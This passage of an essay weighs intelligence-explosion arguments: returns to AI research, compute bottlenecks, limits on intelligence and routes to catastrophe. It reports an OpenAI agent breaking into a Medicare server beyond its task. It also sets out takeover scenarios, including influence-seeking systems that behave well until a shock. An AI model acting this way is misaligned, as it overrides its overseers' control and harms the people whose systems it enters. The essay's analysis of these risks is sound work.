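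Chollet also argued that self-improving systems are already common and don't explode. Science produces better tools for doing science, yet in his view it progresses at a roughly linear pace because the obstacles grow too. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but blamed the linear pace on human bureaucracy. He also pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially. Both examples can be right, because we can infer little about one measure of output from growth in another. Neither science nor the economy has ever relied on researchers that anyone could copy.

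The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the growth would happen inside one machine. He and Yudkowsky argued about this in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where "foom" means a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky attributes the "combustion" case to Hanson, but notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed the summary. In this scenario, no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, so an AI benefits far more from what everyone else discovers than from its own work.

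Hanson's position allows for rapid change. In a 1998 model, he considered an economy in which companies can copy workers by running simulations of scanned human brains, and concluded that it might double within months, even though none of those workers is more intelligent than a person. In the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu similarly find an intelligence explosion implausible but expect the economy eventually to double every year or two. A whole economy of AIs could thus sustain its own growth even if no single AI ever becomes superintelligent.

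### A threshold in the returns to research

More recent versions of the argument replace intelligence with something easier to measure. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI took over all research on AI software while the number of computer chips stayed the same. Software here means everything except hardware, including training methods and data.

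In its simplest example, there is at first one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, and the same chips can then run two researchers. Later doublings take more papers, because the easiest ideas are gone. The outcome depends on how many more:

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if ideas run out quickly | Months | Papers needed if ideas run out slowly | Months |
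|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Progress speeds up if each doubling takes fewer than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more, because the number of researchers also doubles each time.

The general version uses the returns to research, r. Let A be the efficiency of the software and R all the research that anyone has done on it so far. In suitable units,

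$$A = R^{\,r}$$

If r is 2, doubling all past research makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, it makes it only 1.4 times as efficient. Once AI does all the research, R grows at a rate proportional to A, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. The time between doublings then follows in three steps:

1. Doubling A requires multiplying R by 2^(1/r).
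2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. Twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long.

| r | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Months for the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 1, 0.71, 0.50, 0.35 |
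| 1 | 2 times | the same | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 1, 2, 4, 8 |

The self-improvement threshold is at r = 1. Below it, the software in this model keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly, whereas the reaction in a nuclear pile dies out when k is less than 1.

How dramatic the change would be depends on the starting growth rate as well as on r. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) points out that a savings account paying 1 per cent interest grows exponentially without making anyone suddenly rich. At r = 1, growth is also exponential, but software whose efficiency doubles every month becomes about 4,000 times as efficient in a year. Forethought calculates that even with r at 0.7, if the first doubling takes a month, efficiency would rise about 30-fold in a little under a year before growth slowed further. For comparison, it estimates that efficiency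 has recently been doubling about every six months, or increasing fourfold a year.

### What the model does and doesn't need

This argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. The variable A measures how much computation it takes to get a fixed result, such as a given accuracy at labelling photographs, so someone who thinks intelligence is many different abilities can still measure A and estimate r. As with Scott Alexander's box of steroids, the feedback loop requires only the abilities that contribute to it.

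Chalmers notes that if only one ability improves itself, others grow with it only as far as they are connected to it. An explosion in programming ability might bring better scientific reasoning, but one would have to show that separately. He adds that the connection can be indirect, because a system might be able to design other systems with abilities it lacks.

More efficient software also lets developers run more AI researchers, but doesn't necessarily make them smarter. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI make this distinction in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, noting that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. Smarter AI researchers might contribute far more than additional ones, which would raise r. But intelligence has also plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so measuring progress by intelligence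 would lower r.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that r stays constant. If the first doubling takes a month and r stays at 2, the doubling times add up to about 3.4 months, after which efficiency would be infinite. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so r must fall at some point, as easy gains run out and physical limits come closer. Suppose instead that r is 2, 1.5, 1, 0.75 and 0.5 for the next five doublings, which then take 0.71, 0.56, 0.56, 0.71 and 1.41 months. Efficiency still rises 64-fold in about five months, but the last doubling takes longer than the first.

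Thorstad gives a real example of such a curve. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a formula that fitted past population growth well and implied that the world's population would become infinite in November 2026. That month has passed, and the population is a little over 8 billion. It has more than doubled since 1960, but its growth rate fell long before the predicted date. Similarly, evidence that r is above 1 today would show that progress could start to accelerate, but not how far it would go.

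### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing past progress with the human effort behind it. If efficiency doubles every 9 months while cumulative research doubles every 12, r is 12/9, or about 1.3. Forethought collects Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software. The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to each.

| Software | Central estimate of r | Time needed, compared with the last doubling |
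|---|---|---|
| Solvers for logical puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 0.61 times |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 | 0.77 times |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 times |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | 0.94 times |
| Chess | 0.8 | 1.19 times |

Four of the five estimates of r are above 1, but the estimate for image recognition alone ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought gives image recognition the most weight because it is closer to today's leading AI, and reports preliminary evidence that r is at least as high for language models. However, the image-recognition estimate measures the efficiency of training a system, while the simple model depends on the efficiency of running one.

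Ho and Whitfill also get central estimates above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, with wide uncertainty, but they explain why they don't trust these estimates. They measured research effort by counting published papers, and a count of papers on language models misses ideas that came from elsewhere, such as residual connections, which are an important part of today's language models but came largely from work on images. For output, they had only an average rate of progress and had to assume that the rate was constant.

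Another estimate of r used OpenAI's spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. Each year, spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold, staff grew about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold. With two-thirds of the weight on computing power, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. The value of r is the logarithm of 3.0 divided by the logarithm of 3.2, or about 0.96. This is so close to 1 that a small error in any of these figures could push it above 1.

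They also doubt that the model applies to such extreme conditions. Economists developed it for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Applied to AI, it implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress almost instantly. But researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

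Past researchers had more and more computing power to work with, which may have produced much of the progress. If only the number of researchers grows and the chips stay the same, r overstates what they can achieve. Ho and Whitfill illustrate this with a standard formula from economics:

$$\text{research} = \text{computing power}^{2/3} \times \text{researchers}^{1/3}$$

If the number of researchers doubles and computing power doesn't change, research speeds up by only 26 per cent (2 to the power 1/3). For progress to accelerate, r would then have to be above 3 instead of above 1. None of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates is that high. With r at 1.4, each doubling would take about 1.3 times as long as the last, compared with 0.82 times without the computing bottleneck.

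Forethought answers that better software also reduces the computation that experiments need. If a training run needs half as much computation, the same chips can do twice as many runs. This would weaken the bottleneck considerably if small experiments were a reliable guide to large models. Josephson reports evidence against that in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, finding that the algorithmic improvements that help the largest models most also tend to need the most computation to find and test.

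The bottleneck could be tighter still. In Ho and Whitfill's formula, enough extra researchers can always make up for a lack of chips. Another formula, which economists call CES (constant elasticity of substitution), allows for a limit on this. With computing power K, researchers L and equal weights, it is

$$\text{research} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

When ρ is negative, the second term shrinks towards zero as L grows. Even infinitely many researchers can therefore speed up research by at most a factor of 2 to the power −1/ρ from a starting point where K and L are both 1. For a ρ of −0.2, that limit is 2⁵, or 32, close to the factor of about 30 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. The limit is 4 for a ρ of −0.5 and over 1,000 for a ρ of −0.1. The essay quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of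 how strongly AI research depends on both inputs together.

A 30-fold limit on the speedup would rule out endless acceleration on a fixed number of chips, but it would initially allow a year's progress in about 12 days. People could easily mistake that pace for an intelligence explosion.

In practice, developers are also buying more chips. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year and that the cost of a given level of performance falls about tenfold. Together, these trends could increase the number of AI researchers 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. If AI and human researchers contributed equally at some point, total research effort would be about 13 times as large a year later. This calculation assumes that current trends continue. It doesn't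 require r to be above 1, because much of the growth comes from human work and spending.

### How much AI speeds up AI research now

The model assumes that AI does all the research. As long as people still do part of it, they limit the pace. If AI did 80 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would be five times as fast. Improving the AI further would not speed it up any more until the AI could take over some of the remaining 20 per cent.

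AI does not yet do all the work at the leading companies. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents still needed human help with most research tasks that would take a person more than two hours. An agent's success rate doesn't directly show how much it speeds up research, because someone has to find and correct the failures, and the tasks that agents complete may not be the ones that were holding up the project.

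Researchers' own estimates of how much faster AI makes them aren't reliable either. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer over tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed that the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 19 per cent figure is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason for caution about companies' own estimates.

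Developers have been spending more on chips and staff, so faster progress alone doesn't prove there is a feedback loop. Showing that AI was responsible would require separating its contribution from the effect of the extra spending.

Forecasts therefore still depend heavily on judgement. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the same work. In 2026, one of its forecasters moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and another moved his by a similar amount. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* combines r with the initial speed-up when AI takes over research and the distance to the limits of software. A commenter objected that half the inputs to one of the paper's estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees. The paper also draws on much of the same data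 as Forethought's earlier paper, so agreement between the two adds little evidence.

Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now be more useful than further modelling. A company could randomly assign research teams different computing budgets and compare how much each team improves the software. If teams with small budgets did nearly as well as the others, computing power would be less of a bottleneck than the economists' formulas suggest. Another experiment would test whether methods that work in small models also work in large ones, but only a few companies have enough chips to run it at the scale that matters.

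## Limits on what more intelligence can do

An AI that sped up AI research might take capability a long way before progress slowed. How far it could go is the subject of the no-ceiling claim, which can mean at least three things:

1. Infinite capability: whatever level a system reaches, a better one is possible.
2. Capability far above human: limits exist, but they are so far above us that they hardly matter.
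3. Power to achieve any goal: a sufficiently intelligent system could get whatever it wanted from the world.

Hardly anyone outside fiction defends infinite capability. Ian McDonald's story "Verthandi's Ring" describes intelligence as the energy "to which all other physical laws must eventually kneel". *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) questions a vaguer and more common assumption, often made implicitly, that the power of a superintelligence is "practically unbounded", though any real system has to obey the laws of physics.

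Being far more capable than humans doesn't guarantee that a system can achieve every goal. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel imagines a chess game in which a superintelligence starts with only its king and pawns. A casual player with a full set of pieces can exchange them one by one and win. The superintelligence loses despite being by far the better player, because it has no winning moves.

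### What mathematics rules out

A result from November 2026 gives an unusually exact example of a limit. Matrices are grids of numbers, and AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying them. The school method for two matrices with n rows and columns takes about n³ multiplications, because the answer has n² entries and each takes n multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this method repeatedly to blocks of a large matrix lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

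By 2024 researchers had reduced the exponent for multiplying two n × n matrices to about 2.371. It can't go below 2, since any method has to write down the n² entries of the result. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes exponent 2 as the goal mathematicians hoped to reach.

On 2 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable for matrix multiplication. Several mathematicians then proved it in their own ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives a method step by step. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better.

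Maier (2026) explains the second proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If a faster method existed, someone could use it to repeatedly compress a kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. Enough compression would make the network smaller than the minimum size established by a separate proof, so the faster method can't exist. OpenAI formalised the result in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

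The last column of the table gives the rough number of operations for matrices with a million rows, leaving out constant factors.

| Method | Exponent | Extra work when n doubles | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 times | 10¹⁸ |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Best known in 2024 | 2.371 | 5.2 times | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
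| What many expected | 2 | 4 times | 10¹² |

People took 55 years to get from 2.81 to 2.371, and AI covered the remaining distance within months. On these figures, that distance was worth only a factor of about five, and the further factor of 32 that many researchers had hoped for doesn't exist. A system can be much better than people at research and still make little progress on a particular problem because little improvement is possible.

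The ceiling also applies only to how the number of arithmetic operations grows for very large matrices, and Maier notes that it wouldn't change practical computing. A programmer might still find a way to solve the original problem with fewer multiplications.

### What nobody can predict

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small differences grow exponentially. If an error in the starting measurements doubles every d days, a forecast stays useful for about

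$$T = d \, \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{largest tolerable error}}{\text{starting error}}\right)$$

If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days and a forecaster can tolerate 32 times the starting error, the forecast is good for ten days. Measuring the atmosphere ten times as accurately adds less than a week, and 1,000 times as accurately adds about 20 days. In the real atmosphere, better measurements add less time than this, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks. A more intelligent forecaster could make better use of the measurements, but couldn't work out the digits that nobody measured.

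Chance also limits how much intelligence can improve a forecast. If an event has a 70 per cent probability, a forecaster who says 60 per cent will have an average squared error of 0.22, and one who says 70 per cent will have 0.21. Perfect judgement improves the score by only 0.01. The remaining 0.21 is irreducible error, like the floor in the scaling laws for language models.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists associated with Princeton University, think trained people are already close to this limit in many fields. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, quotes their prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events like elections. The prediction is useful because it could turn out to be wrong. We can't infer how close people are to the limit just from knowing that some error is irreducible, and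 the answer may be quite different for elections, earthquakes and drug side effects.

Controlling something often doesn't require being able to forecast it. For example, a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a forecast of next month's weather.

### Waiting for the world

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading all the existing literature and thinking hard about it. Researchers need experiments, which often give contradictory results that lead to more experiments. Greater intelligence doesn't make the processes in living cells run faster.

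More intelligence could speed up drug discovery without shortening the trials that follow. If a drug takes five years to discover and seven to test in people, an AI that made discovery instantaneous would cut the total from 12 years to seven. Learning whether the drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, unless an earlier sign, such as a change in cholesterol, reliably predicts the outcome. Trials are also needed to find out whether the sign is reliable.

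Kelly overstates the case when he writes that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy without waiting for a new measurement. There may be other old data that nobody has understood properly.

He also argues that a complete simulation of a body would run more slowly than the body, so a faster one has to leave something out. That is reasonable, but the omission is sometimes harmless. AlphaFold doesn't follow every atom as a protein folds, yet it predicts the shape of many proteins in minutes, when laboratory work might take months. But it learned to do this from well over 100,000 protein structures that people had spent decades measuring.

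Thinking also uses energy. Physics sets a minimum for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Today's AI chips use roughly 10⁻¹² joules for each arithmetic operation, hundreds of millions of times as much, although one operation involves many bits. Computers could therefore become much more efficient before reaching the physical limit.

Electricity supply is a much nearer limit. If a one-gigawatt data centre doubled its power use every year, after about 12 years it would need as much electricity as the whole world now generates. More efficient chips would postpone this, but only once someone had built the factories and obtained the materials to make them.

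### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts most of Kelly's examples but still expects very fast progress. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. He proposes asking, in the same way, how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon.

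He lists five factors that can hold intelligence back. He also thinks that some of them will yield over time:

| Factor | Example | What more intelligence might do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on animals take months | Find laboratory methods that replace some of them |
| Lack of data | Particle physicists can't choose between their theories | Help to build a bigger accelerator sooner |
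| Complexity and chaos | The paths of three bodies under gravity | Very little |
| Human constraints | Rules for clinical trials, and people's habits | Improve the trial system, within the law |
| Physical laws | The speed of light | Nothing |

Amodei therefore rejects the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world within seconds or days. He also rejects the view that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

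His boldest estimate is for biology. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He argues that the same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck, and that many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He adds that the successful projects were often small and poorly funded, and that many didn't depend on each other, so researchers could have pursued them in parallel.

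These are decent reasons to expect a speed-up, but they don't establish the figure of ten. Scientists with one success behind them also get more money, equipment and good students, which would produce repeat discoverers even if skill mattered less. The missed opportunity with CRISPR is also clearer in hindsight. Researchers linked the system to immunity only around 2005, after they searched databases of genetic sequences and found pieces of virus DNA in it. A brilliant biologist in 1990 would have had far fewer sequences to search.

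### How far above people the limits are

Kelly argues that intelligence must be finite because every other physical quantity, including temperature, seems to be. Even if he is right, the limit could be far above human intelligence. Temperature may have a maximum, but it must be at least the 15 million degrees or so at the centre of the Sun, which is far hotter than anything in everyday life. Kelly asks a better question when he asks what evidence we have that human intelligence isn't already at the limit.

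Chess programs seem to be near the limit of their game and are still far better than any person. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* gives a rating of 3545 for the program Stockfish and 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. Taken at face value, a difference of 706 points means that Carlsen would score fewer than two points in 100 games, though this is only a rough guide because programs and people mostly earn their ratings in separate competitions. Perfect play exists in chess because the game has a finite number of positions, and the best programs now draw so often that organisers make them start from unbalanced positions.

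François Chollet suspects that general intelligence has less room to improve. In posts from March 2026 that Smith quotes, Chollet describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio", which fits his definition of it as efficiency at learning. He compares improving it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, because a ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder. He thinks the most intelligent people are close to the limit but not at it, and that people can get most of machines' other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, from tools.

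Even if Chollet is right about the ratio, capability may not be close to a limit. An engine that turns 80 per cent of its fuel's energy into motion can become at most 1.25 times as efficient, but its owner can burn more fuel or buy more engines. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a model, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million copies at the slower speed would do ten million person-years of thinking each year, even if none were cleverer than a good scientist.

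Another of Smith's examples is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. No single employee knows how to make them, because the method consists of countless small techniques spread across the workforce. An AI with access to enough sensors might collect these techniques and test improvements quickly, which would depend more on handling a lot of data than on being exceptionally clever. Smith also suggests that parts of nature follow "cloud laws", patterns too complicated for people to grasp but regular enough for AI to use, as it already uses the patterns in language.

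Progress in language is an encouraging but limited precedent for other fields, because developers had trillions of words to train on. There is no comparable record of how factories run or how economies respond to new policies, so in many fields someone would have to collect the data first.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor make a different objection to the idea that a superintelligence could achieve anything. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", partly because the usual idea combines capability, or what a system can do, with power, or how much it can change the world around it. They argue that people's power comes more from their tools than from raw intelligence. Someone with a digger and a bank loan can move far more earth than an equally intelligent ancestor could.

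If a system's capability is separate from its power, people can restrict its power without making it less capable. For example, they can give a program only the access it needs for its job and check what it does. But the separation is imperfect, because a system can use its capability to gain power. A system that is good enough at finding security flaws might obtain access that nobody intended to give it, and one that is good at business could earn the money for better tools.

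Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them and from getting people to adopt those products. Each step moves at its own pace, so they expect the largest economic effects to take decades. Their model of a "normal" technology is electricity. The economic historian Paul David showed that American factories got much of the benefit of electric motors only in the 1920s, some 40 years after the first power stations, because owners first had to redesign buildings and working methods around them.

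Something similar may be happening in medicine. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models but has increased its number of radiologists by 55 per cent. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and a tool that makes one part cheaper can increase demand for the rest.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that adoption will be slow where mistakes are dangerous. It objects to calling AI "normal", because AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. These views are compatible, since a change can be both slow and enormous.

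By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were putting more emphasis on how large the change could be. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. They chart opinions on two axes, how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks to its effects, and argue that too few people take both seriously. They say that people who point out the bottleneck in drug trials should go on to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and how regulators would have to change.

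They cite the forecast of a century's progress in a few years, with a link to Amodei's essay, as an example of ignoring bottlenecks. This is unfair, because the essay discusses bottlenecks for pages. They and Amodei actually disagree about how quickly the bottlenecks can be overcome.

Fewer of these limits apply in mathematics than in any other field. A mathematician needs no laboratory, volunteers or permit, and others can check the answer. If intelligence matters a lot when nothing else is in the way, the effect should appear first in mathematics, and it has. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, agrees with Thorstad that new knowledge gets harder to find. But he opens with the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI solved in 88 hours after mathematicians had failed to solve it since the 1930s. AI also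 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. So even the best human mathematicians had not reached the limit of what intelligence can do in mathematics.

The economy has changed much less. Smith, writing soon after the Jacobian result, found decent but unremarkable productivity growth, no significant disruption to employment, and slightly more long-distance lorry drivers in America than ten years earlier. He considers two explanations. Obstacles such as regulation and slow-moving organisations may be delaying the benefits, or extra intelligence may be worth less outside fields like mathematics and programming.

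There is evidence that the models are part of the reason. Kapoor and colleagues, like Naam, think AI is improving faster at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. A company whose work is mostly open-ended may gain little from today's models, even if its managers are eager to use them. But this is a weakness of particular models in 2026, and better training might remove it.

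Slow adoption is poor evidence of a ceiling on capability, because a hospital waiting for a regulator's approval and a hospital whose AI can't do the job would both show no improvement in this year's accounts.

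## How far arguments about catastrophe depend on the idea

People who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about how it would happen. Some fear that a single AI will rapidly improve itself and seize power. Others expect people to lose control over many years as AI takes over more of their work and decisions, or worry about an AI that is dangerous in one field and mediocre in the rest. These arguments need very different amounts of the four claims:

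| Argument | Single quantity | Formula | Threshold | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI suddenly takes over | Not needed, but skill at AI research has to bring other skills with it | Not needed | Self-improvement threshold, or growth nearly as fast without it | Limits far above human level |
| People gradually lose control | Not needed, but AI has to become good at most kinds of work | Not needed | Not needed | Limits at about human level are enough if AI is cheaper |
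| An uneven AI does great damage | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | High limits in one dangerous field |

### A sudden takeover

In 2013 Yudkowsky summarised the case for worrying about self-improving AI as four theses:

1. Intelligence explosion: by improving itself, an AI could become far more capable in what people would consider a short time.
2. Orthogonality: a very capable mind could have almost any goals.
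3. Complexity of value: human values are complicated, so a simple instruction such as "make humans happy" can't convey them.
4. Instrumental convergence: whatever an AI's final goals are, it will usually want matter and energy, and will want to keep those goals unchanged.

Together, these claims imply that the goals of the first strongly self-improving AI could largely determine the future. That AI could cause a catastrophe without hating anyone because, in Yudkowsky's words, "you are made of atoms that it can use for something else".

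Only the first thesis is about growth. Yudkowsky supports orthogonality by describing a system that can accurately predict how many paperclips each possible action would produce, connected to machinery that carries out whichever action would produce the most. The result is a very effective agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. This shows that such a mind is possible, but not that anyone is likely to build one. The third thesis measures complexity by the length of the shortest program, as the Legg–Hutter measure does, but it requires only that this length be large. The choice of reference machine, which can reverse a Legg–Hutter ranking, therefore makes little difference here.

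If the first thesis is false, the other three still give people a reason to fear any AI powerful enough to compete with them for resources. But people would have longer to notice and correct a bad goal.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes how one project could win outright. It would need a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources that is large enough for it to dominate the world. Whether an ordinary lead becomes decisive depends on how fast capability is growing. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of the next one, and both improve at the same rate:

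| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 1 week | 67 million times |

The self-improvement threshold is the main reason to expect growth like that in the last two rows. Crossing it isn't strictly necessary, since software in Forethought's model can improve 30-fold within a year without doing so. The limits on improvement also have to be high, because if the leader stops improving not far above human level, the next project catches up six months later.

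Yudkowsky's own scenario depends heavily on the physical world. An AI rewrites its software and buys or steals more computing power until it is clever enough to solve problems such as predicting protein structures. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting protein structures in 2020, without improving itself or being able to do much else. This counts against the view that abilities arrive in order along one scale, but the takeover argument doesn't depend on their order. It depends more on how many experiments would be needed to develop the factories. A design that works first time takes three days, while one that needs 100 rounds, each based on the results of the last, takes ten months.

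The argument doesn't depend on a formula for intelligence either. Yudkowsky prefers to point to examples, and here he treats intelligence as "that sort of smartish stuff coming out of brains".

But arguments about catastrophe do depend on some abilities going together. An AI that excelled at AI research but never learned to deceive people, run factories or break into computers would struggle to take over, unless, as Chalmers suggested, it could build other systems with the skills it lacked.

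Believing in a decisive advantage can be risky even if the belief is false. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that expecting AI to transform society creates pressure to develop it first. A government that thinks the first to develop it will gain a decisive advantage has a strong reason to cut short its safety tests.

### A gradual loss of control

Paul Christiano described two slower catastrophes in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, AI makes people much better at pursuing whatever they can measure. Reported crimes are easier to measure than safety, and a company's profit is easier to measure than whether its products improve anyone's life. As AI gets better at raising the measured numbers, the world moves further from what people wanted and becomes too complicated for them to correct.

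In Christiano's second story, training happens to produce some systems that seek influence. They behave well because good behavior earns them more responsibility. Eventually a shock such as a war makes many of them fail people at the same time, and people can't recover. This story does have a point of no return, but it comes from society's dependence on AI. A hospital that has dismissed its last pharmacist can't easily go back to filling prescriptions by hand, even if its software hasn't changed for years.

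*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, assumes even less, because its argument doesn't require any AI to deceive anyone or seek power. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If machines did most of the work and fought the wars, and their owners paid most of the tax, governments would have less reason to listen to everyone else. People's loss of influence in one area can also reduce their influence in another, as when companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to change employment law.

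All of this could happen gradually. If AI took over a tenth of the remaining human work every year, no year would stand out, but AI would be doing half of today's human work in under seven years and 88 per cent of it in 20.

The argument does need AI to be good at a wide range of things. It would be weaker if AI stayed bad at a few essential tasks, because the people who did them would keep some power, although everyone else might not. Pilots, for example, are a small part of an airline's staff, but they can ground its planes by going on strike. But AI could gain that range one profitable skill at a time, as in Epoch AI's contingent world.

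A more serious objection is that a slow change gives voters time to respond, perhaps by taxing the owners of AI or reserving some decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues worry that competition would discourage such measures, because a country that insisted on slower human decisions could lose out to one that didn't. That claim is about politics and economics, so no measurement of machine intelligence could settle it.

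### Harm from an uneven system

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents released to parliament. The internal agent lacked the safeguards OpenAI usually puts in public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the server of Medicare's statistics service carry out its instructions without an account or password.

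The agent read some of the server's internal files and settings and left a small test file there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the event, by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs.

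None of the four claims is needed to explain this. The agent failed at one website and succeeded at another, and nobody has suggested that it was improving itself. Its behaviour is consistent with instrumental convergence, because access to more data is useful for almost any research task, but the agent could equally have failed to learn which methods were off limits.

The breach was a long way from a catastrophe. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, calling it "minor in terms of direct implications", though he also called it completely unacceptable. A disaster would require a more dangerous target or a more dangerous skill. An AI that was brilliant at designing viruses and poor at everything else could help someone kill millions of people. The number of runs also matters, because if one run in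 100 million ends in a break-in, a billion runs will produce about ten.

### What realists and pluralists fear

Oldenburg and colleagues argue that people's fears about AI depend partly on what they think intelligence is. In their account, realists worry most about a superintelligence with unified goals, and look for control methods that would work on any AI system. Pluralists expect different dangers in different settings, and may put present harms, such as biased software in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation, ahead of a hypothetical superintelligence.

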